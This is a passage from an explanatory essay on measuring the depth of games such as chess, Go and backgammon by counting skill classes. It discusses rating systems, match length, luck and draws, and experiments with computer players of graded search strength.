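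With the standard deviation of 188 points that Duersch and colleagues found for regular chess players, the best of a million players would be about 305 points, or 1.6 classes, stronger than the best of a thousand. The worst player would be weaker by the same amount. The range from worst to best would therefore span 6.4 classes among a thousand players and 9.6 among a million, even though the rules of chess and the typical player's skill would be the same.

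Lambrecht's poker data show something similar. He compared fast Hold'em tournaments with entry fees of $3.50 and $60, which had 5,117 and 617 regulars respectively. The standard deviation of the ratings was nearly the same, at 5.4 and 4.8 points, but the range was 85 points in the $3.50 group and only 39 in the $60 group. Sample size alone would not halve the range, so the $60 tournaments probably also attract fewer very weak and very strong players.

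Real ratings needn't follow a normal distribution at the extremes. In the chess data of Duersch and colleagues, the best of 235,110 players is 7.7 standard deviations above the mean, while a normal distribution would put the best player at about 4.6. Many of the other players have played too few games for their ratings to move far from zero, which makes the standard deviation small and the best player look more exceptional.

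The objection has less force against Mérő's count than against a count from best to worst, because his beginner is a fixed kind of person and only the champion's level can shift. The objection also does little to explain the difference between Go and chess. Europe's Go database has about 54,000 players, and the world chess list has about 218,000 active ones. If skill is normally distributed, the best player in the larger group would be expected to stand about 0.3 standard deviations above the best in the smaller group, which is less than half a class in either game.

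Counting levels between typical players avoids the problem, but the gap between two typical club players is a poor guide to how far a computer program must improve to get from a beginner's level to the champion's. For that purpose, it is better to count from beginner to champion and to state exactly who each of them is.

### Recounting chess and Go

The official rating systems allow a new count for chess and Go. In chess, the regulations of the international federation, FIDE (2023), set the class interval at 200 points. In FIDE's conversion table, which differs slightly from the logistic formula, an expected score of 75% corresponds to 193 points. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, had a rating of about 2840 at the end of 2025. With classes of 193 points, that is 11.6 classes above Mérő's adult beginner, rated 600, and 14.7 above Robertie's absolute beginner, rated zero.

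Go needs a different calculation, since a European rating point is worth more among strong players. The European Go Federation's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe* dates the present rating algorithm to April 2021. For two players on its scale, the formula gives

ln(odds) = 7 · ln( (3300 − weaker rating) / (3300 − stronger rating) )

Each class multiplies the odds by 3, so dividing the result by ln 3, or 1.0986, gives the number of classes. The documentation for skillratings, a software library that includes the European system, puts 30 kyu at −900 points and 1 dan at 2100, with about 100 points per rank.

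The world's best player doesn't compete in European tournaments, so their place on the European scale has to be estimated. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, notes that the scale places an ordinary top-ranked professional at 9.4 dan and suggests that the very best may be close to 10 dan, which is 3,000 points. From 30 kyu to 10 dan, the fraction in the formula is 4,200/300, or 14. Multiplying its logarithm, 2.64, by seven and dividing by 1.0986 gives 16.8 classes. If the chain stops at 9 dan, as Ravera's did, there are 15.0 classes.

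Professionals' ratings offer a rough check on the European formula, which puts 4.4 classes between 7 dan, the traditional level of a new professional, and 10 dan. Shin Jinseo, the strongest professional, had a worldwide Elo rating of 3863 in May 2024. Some professionals are rated around 3050, a little over four classes lower.

A small error in a rating at the top changes the number of classes a great deal. The formula treats a rating of 3300 points, or 13 dan, as infinitely strong, which is consistent with estimates cited by Labelle that perfect play is three ranks above the top professionals. Moving the champion from 10 dan to 10½ dan adds 1.2 classes, as many as the seven ranks from 30 to 23 kyu cover.

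The number of classes depends even more on how many Elo points a rank, or one handicap stone, is worth. Estimates collected by Labelle include about 50 on one Japanese server and about 300 among professionals. The American Go Association's system assumes about 270 at every level. 10 dan is 39 ranks above 30 kyu, so Go would have 10 classes if every rank were worth 50 points and 55 if every rank were worth 270. A talk on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used the rule that a player one stone stronger wins about 75% of the time. If that were true at every level, each rank would be exactly one class and Go would have 39 classes.

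That is close to the 40 that Robertie gives without explanation in his article for The Gammon Press, so he may have counted one class per rank. If so, his figure is far too high, because Ravera's classes are about four ranks wide among weak players. Labelle also considers 270 points a stone clearly too much for weak players.

The count of 16.8 may be a little low. Labelle points out that a player's listed rank is never exactly right, and that these errors make the stronger player's advantage look smaller in the statistics than it is. The correction would probably be larger among weak players, whose strength changes quickly.

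### Rating floors and the choice of beginner

Administrators decide where a rating list starts. On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised the lowest rating on its chess list from 1000 to 1400, according to *New rating regulations come into force* (2024). It also raised the rating of everyone between 1000 and 2000 by 40% of the distance to 2000, a formula that the statistician Jeff Sonas had recommended (*FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*). A player on 1000 went up to 1400, and one on 1800 went up to 1880. About 350,000 people gained points, while nearly 70,000 rated above 2000 gained none.

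Between 29 February and 1 March, the distance from the bottom of the list to Carlsen's rating shrank by 400 points, or two classes, although nobody played any better. Two players who were 200 points apart below 2000 are now 120 apart. The better one's expected score has therefore dropped from 76% to 66%, and at most one of these predictions can be right.

This makes the lower part of any chess count uncertain, even if you ignore the official floor. If the old scale was stretched by the same proportion all the way down, an adult beginner at 600 would be rated 1160 on the new one, and chess would have 8.7 classes instead of 11.6. However, Regan's 600 seems to refer to American ratings, which FIDE didn't change, and the correction may not apply that far down.

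The European Go Federation instead lowered its floor in 2021, from 20 kyu to 30 kyu, and asked players stuck at the old minimum to correct their rank, but it did not change past ranks. Labelle had noticed odd winning statistics below about 12 kyu, which he attributed to the old floor mixing real 20 kyus with much weaker players. gennan, who worked out the revised system, tried to recover the missing ranks from handicap games, but says in *Revised European go ratings* that most of the information is lost. The formula puts 1.7 classes between 30 and 20 kyu, but that figure is largely extrapolated.

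The table shows how the depth of chess and Go depends on the definition of a beginner. The strongest players are Carlsen, rated 2840, in chess and a 10 dan, rated 3000, in Go. A beginner is either someone who has just learned the rules or the weakest player the official list accepts.

| Beginner | Chess starts at | Classes in chess | Go starts at | Classes in Go | Go divided by chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
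| Has just learned the rules, chess at Robertie's zero | 0 | 14.7 | 30 kyu | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Has just learned the rules, chess at Mérő's adult | 600 | 11.6 | 30 kyu | 16.8 | 1.4 |
| Weakest on the list, old floors | 1000 | 9.5 | 20 kyu | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Weakest on the list, present floors | 1400 | 7.5 | 30 kyu | 16.8 | 2.3 |

Go is deeper than chess in every row, but the last row isn't a fair comparison because a 30 kyu has only just learned the rules, while a chess player rated 1400 has already played in tournaments and scored against rated opponents. Two changes to the regulations raised the ratio from 1.6 to 2.3 without any change in how people play. If both scales start at beginners who have just learned the rules, Go is 1.1 to 1.4 times as deep as chess, or 1.9 times if the chess scale really was stretched down to 600. The ratio of 1.6 from the standard deviations is within the full range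 of 1.1 to 1.9, and Robertie's 2.9 is well above it.

Most tournament players are much nearer the floor than the top. ChessStats' *Jin, Sangwoo*, the record of one player, shows that a rating of 1800 ranked 76,376th of 218,279 active players in June 2026. ChessStats' *Shin, Wonseok* shows that a rating of 1570 ranked 157,783rd of 216,808 that spring, so the middle of the list is at roughly 1700. About half of all active players are within 300 points of the floor, or one and a half classes, while the other half are spread over nearly six classes. Moving the bottom of the scale by a few hundred points therefore affects many players, whereas the top classes contain very few.

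Rules also affect the top of the scale, though less. FIDE used to treat any gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, so an elite player gained at least 0.8 points for each win, however weak the opponent. A player would have needed about 240 such wins in a row to gain one class. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that FIDE has dropped this rule for players rated 2650 and above.

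Backgammon's classes are harder to recount. On FIBS, an internet server, new players start at 1500 and the best programs stand at about 2100, according to freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016). The 600-point difference can't simply be divided by 191, which would give about three classes, because 1500 isn't a beginner's rating; everyone starts there, including experts. FIBS also makes the expected result depend on the length of the match, so the same 600 points span less than one class in a match to one point and about three in a match to 25.

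## How luck, match length and draws change the count

Backgammon, like any other game, gains classes when people play longer matches. A player who wins slightly more than half of the games will probably be ahead after a long series, so a small advantage in skill is enough to reach the 75% threshold. Counting long matches instead of single games can therefore change a game's depth more than choosing a different beginner or champion.

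### Longer matches

In best-of-nine chess matches without draws, the stronger player needs to win only 60.8% of games to win 75% of matches. This takes a lead of 76 Elo points. The table applies the same calculation to the 2,200 points between an adult beginner at 600 and a champion at 2800.

| Games in the match | Share of games needed to win 75% of matches | Elo points per class | Classes in chess |
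|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 191 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 67.4% | 126 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 76 | 28.8 |
| 25 | 56.6% | 46 | 47.3 |
| 99 | 53.4% | 23.5 | 94 |

The last column grows roughly with the square root of the number of games. To see why, let the stronger player win each game with probability p. After n games, that player's expected lead, in wins minus losses, is n(2p − 1). The actual lead varies around this figure with a standard deviation of about √n, as long as the players are fairly close in strength. On a bell curve, the chance of finishing ahead is 75% when the expected lead is 0.674 standard deviations, so

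n(2p − 1) ≈ 0.674 · √n, which gives p ≈ 1/2 + 0.337/√n

For scores near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points. A class is therefore about 234/√n points wide, or 78 points for nine games. The formula is inaccurate for a single game, where it gives 234 points instead of 191, but works well for long matches. Playing four times as many games halves the width of a class and doubles the number of classes.

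*Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this as an objection to the whole measure. Its example is "deca-chess", a match of ten chess games won by whoever wins more of them. If a tied match counts as half a win, ten games give the stronger player exactly the same expected score as best of nine, so deca-chess has 28.8 classes. At the post's own threshold of 60%, the count rises from 31 steps for chess to 77 for deca-chess, even though the two games require the same knowledge and strategy.

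Some sports build matches out of smaller contests. In *The New Chess World Champion*, Regan asks whether the 75% score that defines a class should apply to games, sets or matches in tennis. Leaving aside the advantage of serving, a player who wins 52% of the points wins 55% of the games, 64% of the sets and 75% of best-of-five matches. The two players are one class apart if the contest is a match, but only 14 Elo points apart if it is a single point.

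*How often does the best team win* (2017), a study of North American leagues, estimates that baseball would need best-of-75 series to make its playoffs as predictable as basketball's best-of-seven series. By the square-root rule, the difference between two teams affects a single basketball game about 3.3 times as strongly as a single baseball game. This doesn't mean that basketball takes more than three times as much learning.

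### Contests decided partly by chance

The LessWrong post also describes "coin-chess", which begins with the toss of a three-sided coin. On one side the first player wins, on another the second player wins, and on the third they play chess. Even if the best player in the world wins every game of chess, they win only half of the games decided by the coin, for a total of two thirds of all games. Nobody can beat anyone 75% of the time, so coin-chess has a depth of zero, although playing it well takes as much study as chess.

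Regan gives a version with two ordinary coins. If the first comes up heads, the players play the game as usual, and if it comes up tails, the second coin decides the winner. No player's expected score can then exceed 75%, so any game played this way, however difficult, has at most one class.

Richard Garfield, the designer of Magic: The Gathering, calls a similar game "rando-chess". Wizards of the Coast's *You Really Can't Win Them All* describes the rules: the players roll two dice after each turn, and a roll of 12 wins immediately. If a game would otherwise last 40 moves a side, the dice end it early about 90% of the time. Garfield argues that the game has as much skill as chess but rewards it far less. *Luck versus Skill* (2014) describes a milder version, in which the players finish the game and then roll one die, and the loser wins if it lands on 1.

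The same formula covers all of these except the rando-chess with two dice, where the amount of luck depends on how long the game lasts. If chess decides a fraction c of the contests and the rest are effectively coin tosses, a player who scores p at chess has an overall score of

1/2 + c · (p − 1/2)

Here 1 − c is Jerdee and Newman's luck parameter, α. To score 75% overall, a player needs p = 1/2 + 1/(4c), which is impossible if c is below one half.

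| Game | Share decided by chess, c | Highest possible score | Steps at 75% | Steps at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 100% | 11.5 | 31.2 |
| Chess with a die that can reverse the result | 2/3 | 83% | 6.5 | 20.5 |
| Regan's two coins | 1/2 | 75% | at most 1 | 14.9 |
| Coin-chess | 1/3 | 67% | 0 | 9.1 |

Luck of this kind also makes the ratio between two games' counts depend on the threshold. Chess is 3.0 times as deep as coin-chess at a threshold of 51% and 3.4 times as deep at 60%, but at 75% coin-chess has no depth. One of Regan's readers says that winning 51% of the time shows superiority in backgammon, and asks whether each game should have its own threshold. One low threshold for every game would be safer, because separate thresholds would let people choose the ranking they wanted. But very low thresholds are hard to test, because telling 51% from 50% takes thousands of contests.

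Even chess involves some chance. In *Luck in Chess*, Robertie describes two players searching the same tree of possible moves at different speeds. The slower player can still stumble onto the right line, and Robertie concludes that chess is a probabilistic game like backgammon and poker. But a strong enough chess player can make this kind of luck almost irrelevant, whereas no amount of skill affects a coin toss. Elo's curve allows for the kind of luck found in chess, because the expected score still approaches 100% as the rating gap grows.

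### Giving every game the same amount of time

Robertie tries to avoid both problems by comparing contests of equal length. In his article for The Gammon Press, his standard is a tournament chess game, which lasts four to five hours. He treats a 25-point match as the equivalent in backgammon and suggests best of five for Scrabble. Boris, another of Regan's readers, understood this to be the usual method. By his own analysis, which covers high school players to professionals, the method makes tennis about as deep as Go.

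Fixing the time rules out deca-chess as the post describes it. Ten tournament games take at least 40 hours, too long to count as one contest, so chess keeps its 11.5 classes. But nine half-hour games also fit into four and a half hours. If ratings at that speed spanned the same 2,200 points, chess would have 28.8 classes again. The rule works only if people also agree on how to divide the time, which for chess means playing one slow game.

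It helps less with coin-chess. A coin toss takes almost no time, so for each game of chess the players also play an average of two contests that the coin decides. In a typical session with time for one game of chess, the stronger player wins a majority of the three contests with probability 1/4 + p/2, which can't exceed 75%, the same limit as in Regan's version.

Luck partly averages out in longer sessions. Nine games of chess with eighteen coin tosses give about 16 classes, compared with 28.8 for the nine games alone. In a session of any length, the coin tosses lower the count for coin-chess by a factor of at least √3, or about 1.7, because they add variation without adding to the stronger player's expected lead. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested ranking games by Elo per unit of time, and its author replied that this would probably fix deca-chess but not coin-chess. Equal time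 doesn't help for the game with the final die, because the players spend the whole four hours on chess and the count stays at 6.5.

Backgammon is the real game for which this matters most. Backgammon Galore explains that Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who beat Regan at shogi, adapted the chess rating system to backgammon at the request of a friend, Kent Goulding. For a rating lead of D and a match to N points, his formula gives the stronger player a winning probability of

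P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D·√N/2000))

With N = 25, this is exactly the chess formula. A player with a 200-point lead then has a 76% chance of winning, compared with 66.6% in a match to 9 points and 55.7% in a match to 1. Kaufman's formula therefore equates a 25-point match with a game of chess, as Robertie does.

According to an estimate from freerangestats.info, a master beats a beginner in about 75% of one-point matches and nearly all matches to 11 or more. In the formula, a 75% chance in a one-point match corresponds to a rating difference of 954 points, which gives the master a 97% chance in an 11-point match and a lead of exactly five classes in a 25-point match. Robertie's figure of 8 is higher, but it covers a wider range of players.

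However, results from actual matches suggest that length matters less than the square root implies. MK (2023), in *Circular Circus*, reprints a test that Jim Williams posted in 1998. Williams collected about 40,000 online matches to 1, 3 or 5 points between experienced players and calculated the value of N that best fit the formula for each length. It was 1.6 for both one-point and three-point matches and 2.1 for five-point matches, with a standard error of about 0.25. Going from one point to five should multiply the number of classes by 2.2 under the square-root formula, but Williams's figures give a factor of only 1.15.

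A more recent analysis found that match length had no effect. Chow (2023) reports that Art Benjamin, Richard Stubbe and Susan Martonosi studied about 19,000 matches played to between 5 and 17 points. They measured skill by the size of a player's errors, and the difference in skill predicted the winner equally well at every match length. Chow thinks the most plausible explanation, if the finding is right, is that errors matter little until near the end of a match, so the stronger player is only a slight favourite to be ahead when the deciding stage begins.

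The doubling cube may also affect the count. It lets a player offer to double the stakes during a game, so even a long match can end after a few games, and MK points out that a 15-point match can end after one. But the cube also gives players more decisions to get right. In the same discussion, Axel Reichert describes having a program play expert against casual settings until the expert side had 1,000 points. The casual side scored 321 points without the cube and 103 when it had to handle the cube itself.

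Neither collection includes 25-point matches, so they don't disprove Robertie's figure. But they make it risky to calculate the depth of a 25-point match from results in short ones.

The four-hour standard is a convention based on the usual length of a chess game. If the standard were about an hour, with backgammon matches to 6 points, Robertie's 8 classes for backgammon would fall to 3.9 by Kaufman's formula. Chess players would have to play faster, and nobody knows whether the number of classes in chess would fall by the same proportion. If it didn't, the comparison between the two games would depend on whether the standard was one hour or four.

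### Draws

On average, a draw affects a rating in the same way as a coin toss, since both give each player half a point. If a share d of the games end in draws and the stronger player wins a share r of the others, the expected score is

1/2 + (1 − d) · (r − 1/2)

If the stronger player wins three quarters of the games that have a winner, the rating gap is 191 points without draws, 186 points when 2% of games are drawn, and 89 points when half are drawn. Regan reports draw rates of well over 50% in top-level chess and under 2% in shogi, while Go tournaments use rules that make draws impossible. Draws therefore greatly narrow the rating gaps between elite chess players but have almost no effect in shogi or Go.

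In an extreme case that Regan describes, the 2014 championship for chess programs, Komodo beat Stockfish 33.5 to 30.5 in the final, and only 11 of the 64 games had a winner. Based on the full score, Komodo was 16 rating points stronger. Counting only the 11 decisive games, which it won 7 to 4, it was 97 points stronger, although so few games leave a lot of uncertainty.

One of Regan's readers argued that draws hide some of the depth of chess. A chess player has to play much better than the opponent to win, while in Go or shogi playing slightly better is enough. He estimated that chess would have 17 or 18 classes if a class meant a 75% chance of playing better by any margin. That would put chess level with Go or slightly ahead, since Go has 16.8 classes under the European rating formula.

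His estimate seems too high. If each player's performance varies along a bell curve and a game is drawn when the two performances are close enough, fitting 17 or 18 of his classes into 2,200 points would require about 64% of games between equal players to be drawn at every level down to beginners. With a draw rate of 50% above a rating of 2400 and 20% below it, the count rises only from 11.5 to 12.4. Regan himself sees no need for a correction, because holding a stronger player to a draw is a legitimate part of chess skill.

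Draws hide small advantages in a single game, but over a match those advantages add up, and luck obscures them less because draws are less random than coin tosses. If half the games in deca-chess end in draws, a class is 53 points wide instead of 76, and the count rises from 29 to about 41.

Draws also limit how far above humans a chess program can be rated. If a player rated 2800 draws just one game in 50 against a program and loses the rest, the player scores 1%. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to a rating gap of 798 points, so Regan concludes that the program's rating can't go above about 3600. To reach 4000, it would have to allow only one draw in 500 games. The limit of 3600 allows just over four classes above the human champion. Programs face a similar limit against each other. Regan suggested that the best programs of 2014, rated about 3300, might already be able to draw at least one game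 in five against any opponent, which would keep every player's rating below 3700.

His notes for the University at Buffalo course *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) put the best programs above 3600 and four class units above the best humans. Those ratings are consistent with the calculation because programs earn them largely against other programs, while the limit of 3600 applies to results against a human rated 2800 who can still draw one game in 50.

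### Deep games that need no skill

These objections concern how much of a game's skill the count measures. A more basic problem is that a contest can have enormous depth without involving any skill. The standard example is comparing heights. With an accurate enough ruler, the taller person always wins, so the chain can include almost everyone alive. One commenter on the LessWrong post puts the depth at 7 billion.

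A less accurate ruler would lower the number but wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The taller of two people then wins 75% of the time if the real difference is about 0.95 centimetres, so adults between 1.4 and 2.1 metres tall fall into about 73 classes, far more than any published count for Go. Measuring everyone four times and averaging would double the number, just as longer matches do in chess. The LessWrong post proposes replacing the win threshold with a unit based on effort, but its author concedes that height contests remain a problem.

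Ordinary games can also be trivially deep if the chain may include any possible player. Cauwet and colleagues, for example, imagine 2^b weak players who write b-bit numbers on the board to settle which of them resigns. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) works out how large b can be by counting how much information each player can pass to the other while both a win and a loss are still possible.

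For tic-tac-toe, which has about one human skill level, they get 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies and therefore a chain of at least 47 players. For Go, they show that b is at least 1,000, so the chain has at least 2^1000 players, a number with 302 digits.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that these strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle in which the lowest player beats the highest. The formal definition of depth allows this because it requires only that each player beat the next. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock beats one who always plays scissors, who beats one who always plays paper. These players count as a chain of three, even though the last beats the first.

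Cycles like this matter less among people who are trying to win. Czarnecki and colleagues find that cycles become rarer toward the top in nine real games, and they think humans are unlikely to use the strategies that form the very long ones. A single rating is therefore most trustworthy among strong players. Near the bottom of the scale, one player may beat another because of style rather than strength.

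Restricting the chain to people who are trying to win removes the players who write numbers on the board, but it leaves the height contest as deep as before. Requiring that a person can climb the steps by learning the game excludes the height contest too, because studying doesn't make anyone taller. Mérő's chain meets this condition for chess, since a world champion was once a beginner.

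## Experiments with computer players of graded strength

Go and chess have different players, so a wider range of ratings in one game may come from its players rather than the game itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by making copies of one computer program that search more or less before each move, then having the same copies play several different games. The playing-level complexity for that set of copies is the rating difference between the strongest and the weakest, which can't depend on which people took up which game.

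Most of these experiments use Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program simulates games from the current position, largely at random at first, and then tries the most successful moves more often. It usually plays better with more simulations. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Simulation-based Strategy Analysis* (2019) uses the number of simulations as a stand-in for human skill, with 100, 2,500 and 5,000 for weak, moderate and strong Scrabble players.

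### Board sizes and rules

Cauwet and colleagues tried the method on ordinary Go and four less familiar games:

- In NoGo, players place stones as in Go, but captures are illegal and the first player without a legal move loses.
- In Y, the winner is the first player to connect all three sides of the board.
- In Chinese Dark Chess, the pieces start face down, and a player can use a move to turn one over.
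- In Killall-Go, Black starts with several extra stones, and White wins if even one white stone survives.

The table gives the ranges in Elo points. In the standard version of NoGo and Y, the programs draw colours at random and the first player picks the opening. Under the pie rule, one player makes the first move and the other decides whether to swap sides. The last column shows the range for the prescribed first move that gives the widest one. In Killall-Go, the standard version has four extra stones, and the last two columns vary the number of stones instead.

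| Game and board | Copies | Simulations per move | Standard | Pie rule | Best fixed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoGo, 5×5 | 7 | 125–8,000 | 186 | 186 | 208 |
| NoGo, 6×6 | 7 | 125–8,000 | 263 | 277 | 358 |
| NoGo, 7×7 | 4 | 125–1,000 | 305 | 337 | 351 |
| Y, size 4 | 6 | 1–1,024 | 885 | 910 | 907 |
| Y, size 5 | 7 | 1–4,096 | 947 | 1,186 | 1,128 |
| Chinese Dark Chess, 4×8 | 6 | 300–25,000 | 271 | – | – |
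| Chinese Dark Chess, 8×8 | 6 | 300–25,000 | 324 | – | – |
| Go, 9×9 | 15 | 50–750 | 349 | – | – |
| Killall-Go, 9×9 | 15 | 50–750 | 1,382 | 1,690 | 1,382 |

The range is wider on the larger board in every game, but the evidence is stronger for some comparisons than for others. In NoGo, the 7×7 figure covers only four copies, all of which also played on the smaller boards. Unless extra search makes a copy weaker, the range of those four on 6×6 can't exceed the 263 points for the full set, so the difference between 6×6 and 7×7 is larger than it looks. The difference between 5×5 and 6×6 is less certain. With 500 games per setting, chance can easily shift a total by 30 or 40 points, and the difference shrinks from 77 points to 38 when the programs choose their own openings.

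A fixed number of simulations is also spread across more moves on a larger board. The weakest NoGo copy has five simulations for each possible opening move on 5×5 but fewer than three on 7×7, so its play on 7×7 is closer to random. This weaker bottom player probably accounts for part of the extra range.

In the game of Y, the larger board had an extra copy of the computer player, with 4,096 simulations, although the paper says the two boards used the same set of players. Each fourfold increase in search adds an average of 177 points on size 4 and 158 on size 5, so the standard figures don't show that the larger board is deeper. Under the pie rule, the averages are 182 and 198, which do suggest that it is.

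Doubling the board in Chinese Dark Chess adds only 53 points to the range, but draws make the increase look much smaller than it is. When each copy played a fixed opponent, 53% to 72% of games on the large board ended in draws, compared with 28% to 50% on the small one. Counting only games with a winner, the range is about 500 points on the small board and 1,200 on the large one. These figures are approximate because the paper rounds win and loss rates to whole percentages.

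The pie rule can change a game's count of skill levels without changing anything after the first move. If one opening wins for whoever plays it, the player who moves first always wins, and the stronger player scores about 50%. Under the pie rule, nobody plays that opening, because the opponent would swap sides. In an artificial example by Cauwet and colleagues, this raises the stronger player's score from 50% to 75%, a difference of one full class. They also prove that the pie rule can't separate two players more than the best fixed first move does. It can give a larger separation among three or more players, as it did in Y on the larger board.

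### The large gap between Killall-Go and Go

On a 9×9 board, Killall-Go appears to be four or five times as deep as Go, with 7.2 to 8.8 classes compared with 1.8 for Go. The players were versions of the program GnuGo that used 50 to 750 simulations, in steps of 50.

A few large jumps produce most of the difference. With four extra stones, the range grows from 275 points for the first five versions to 1,382 for all fifteen, and four of the ten added versions account for 1,078 of the 1,107 additional points. The largest jump, 417 points, comes from raising the search from 500 to 550 simulations. Cauwet and colleagues call the result unstable. When they compared 400 and 500 simulations in another program, HappyGo, they found little difference between the two games.

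The small number of games may be another weakness. Each jump in rating matches a score out of 24, such as 22 out of 24 for the 417-point jump, so each pair probably played about 24 games. Five of the ten added versions left the total unchanged and none lowered it, which suggests that scores below 50% counted as zero. If so, lucky results raised the total, but unlucky ones never lowered it. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a score of 22 out of 24, but it could account for several hundred points over fourteen steps.

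### Why neighbouring gaps don't add up

When Cauwet and colleagues added up the gaps between neighbouring copies, they got a different range than when they compared the strongest copy directly with the weakest. They don't report the size of the mismatch.

For example, if A scores 75% against B and B scores 75% against C, the two gaps add up to 382 points, so A should score 90% against C. If A actually scores 85%, the direct gap is only 301 points. Cauwet and colleagues suggest setting a floor and a ceiling on the chance of winning, as some models of exam results do. If even a hopeless player wins 1% of the time, no direct gap can exceed 798 points, or 4.2 classes, however many classes the chain has.

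Rating gaps can fail to add up even when head-to-head results put the players in a clear order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, study games in which a first player narrowly beats both a second and a third, while the second crushes the third. If the first player wins 55% of games against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third, the gaps from first to second and from second to third add up to 546 Elo points, but the direct gap from first to third is 35. If all three play each other equally often, Elo even rates the second player above the first, because the second has the higher total score.

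Bertrand and colleagues replace the single rating with a strength and a consistency for each player. The logarithm of the odds of winning is the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. When both players are consistent, a small difference in strength decides many games. This fits the European Go ranks, where a class is four ranks wide near the bottom and one near the top. Their method predicted held-out results better than Elo on average across a collection of games between programs.

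They also tested it on games between people. In 4.7 million online chess games between strong players, the method found a clear ranking once they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. It found a less clear ranking in StarCraft II, a strategy video game. But a clear ranking doesn't guarantee that the gaps between players add up. Other studies cited in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also find breaks in the ranking itself, among Go programs and in human chess results.

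A long chain of classes therefore implies less than it seems to. Twelve classes in chess still means that thirteen players could be ranked so that each scores 75% against the next, but we can't infer how the first would do against the last, or even against the fourth. Dividing a range of ratings by 191 gives the right number of classes only if the ratings reflect results between players of similar strength. This also weakens one argument against the largest counts for Go, since ten more classes above a European 9 dan need not mean that the world champion would win 59,000 games for each loss to that player.

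Searching for the longest possible chain makes the problem worse, because it favours pairs in which one player's style happens to work well against the other's, or in which one player did unusually well in a short series of games. The count therefore tends to be too high, especially with many players and few games per pair.

### Ladders as a general test of depth

*Depth in Strategic Games*, by Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues, gives a more theoretical version of the idea of graded programs. They imagine plotting the strength of the best available strategy against the resources it needs, such as calculations, memory or the length of its instructions, and call the result a strategy ladder. In a deep game, adding resources allows a somewhat better strategy at every step of the ladder. A shallow game has a simple strategy that can't be improved with any practical amount of resources. That strategy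 may be plain search or "one weird trick".

They propose trying this on small games but report no measurements. Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues also report no experiment in their seminar note, *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*. They argue that a game may be deep for one player and shallow for another, so nobody can rank two games by depth without specifying who is playing. They suggest testing a set of benchmark games with many different programs and looking for results that are consistent across the programs.

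The Digital Ludeme Project at Maastricht University had a practical use for such a test. It set out to reconstruct the lost rules of ancient games, and a set of rules that gives players nothing to learn is unlikely to be the original one. Browne (2018), in *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games*, proposed comparing win rates among programs of different strength. Browne (2022), in *Measuring Games*, presented a fast version:

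1. Give the weaker copy a small number of simulations for each legal move, and the stronger copy twice as many.
2. Record how often the stronger copy wins.
3. Double both budgets and repeat until time runs out, usually after 20 seconds.
4. Fit a line through the results and extend it to the next doubling.

Tying the budget to the number of legal moves avoids the problem with the NoGo boards, where the same budget meant less search per move. As a check, Browne included a game in which players fill the board and then roll a die to decide the winner. Extra search gave no advantage in that game, and in very simple games such as tic-tac-toe the advantage soon disappeared.

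But the method measures the benefit of one more doubling of search, not the number of classes, and the result depends on where testing stops. With four hours of testing, chess reached 16 simulations per legal move, while full-size Go reached only four in twelve hours. Large games may look deep partly because the test ends while extra search is still improving play. Browne's chart of about 30 games has Go at the top but puts Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game, ahead of chess.

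Similar results from weaker and stronger versions of a program don't prove that a game is shallow either. *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus*, by Nelson, tested one program on 62 simple single-player video games with 1 to 1,024 simulations per move. Its overall win rate levelled off at 26%, and only about a dozen games separated the weaker versions from the stronger ones. In more than half of the games, the program rarely won with any number of simulations. Nelson warns that such a test would reject games that offer plenty to learn but that this program happens to play badly.

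*Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) found that in most of the tabletop games it tested, luck decided more of the results as the players improved, because good players don't waste a good hand. The study fixed the shuffles and dice rolls in 200 ways and had equally strong copies of a program play each set-up 1,000 times. The programs ranged from random players to ones with 250 milliseconds per move. In Catan, the set-up made no difference to random players, but when three copies of a better program played, the first player's chance of winning ranged from 4% to 56% across most of the set-ups.

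Jerdee and Newman's formula gives each game a single share of luck, but according to these results, that share can grow with skill. The upper classes in card and dice games may therefore be harder to tell apart than the lower ones. *Quantum Checkers* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with copies of a program that used 200, 400 and 800 simulations on a 5×5 board. More search helped in ordinary checkers, but when the rules added random outcomes, the order of the copies became less regular, probably because chance hid the small differences between them.

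### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

The cleanest test of board size comes from Hex, in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game entirely by playing itself, and saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training. The versions differed in network size and length of training, but all used the same amount of search per move.

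Hex also has natural endpoints. The scale starts at random play and ends at perfect play, which the program MoHex can manage on boards up to 9×9, so the range doesn't depend on which copies a researcher includes. Jones's fitted curves give a range of 240 points on 3×3 and 1,860 on 9×9, or 1.3 and 9.7 classes. The range grows by 270 points for each step in board size, although he states 500 in the text.

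On every board size, ten times as much training computation added about 500 points, until play was perfect. Moving up one class therefore took about 2.4 times as much computation, so for this family of programs, a class meant the same thing in small and large versions of the game.

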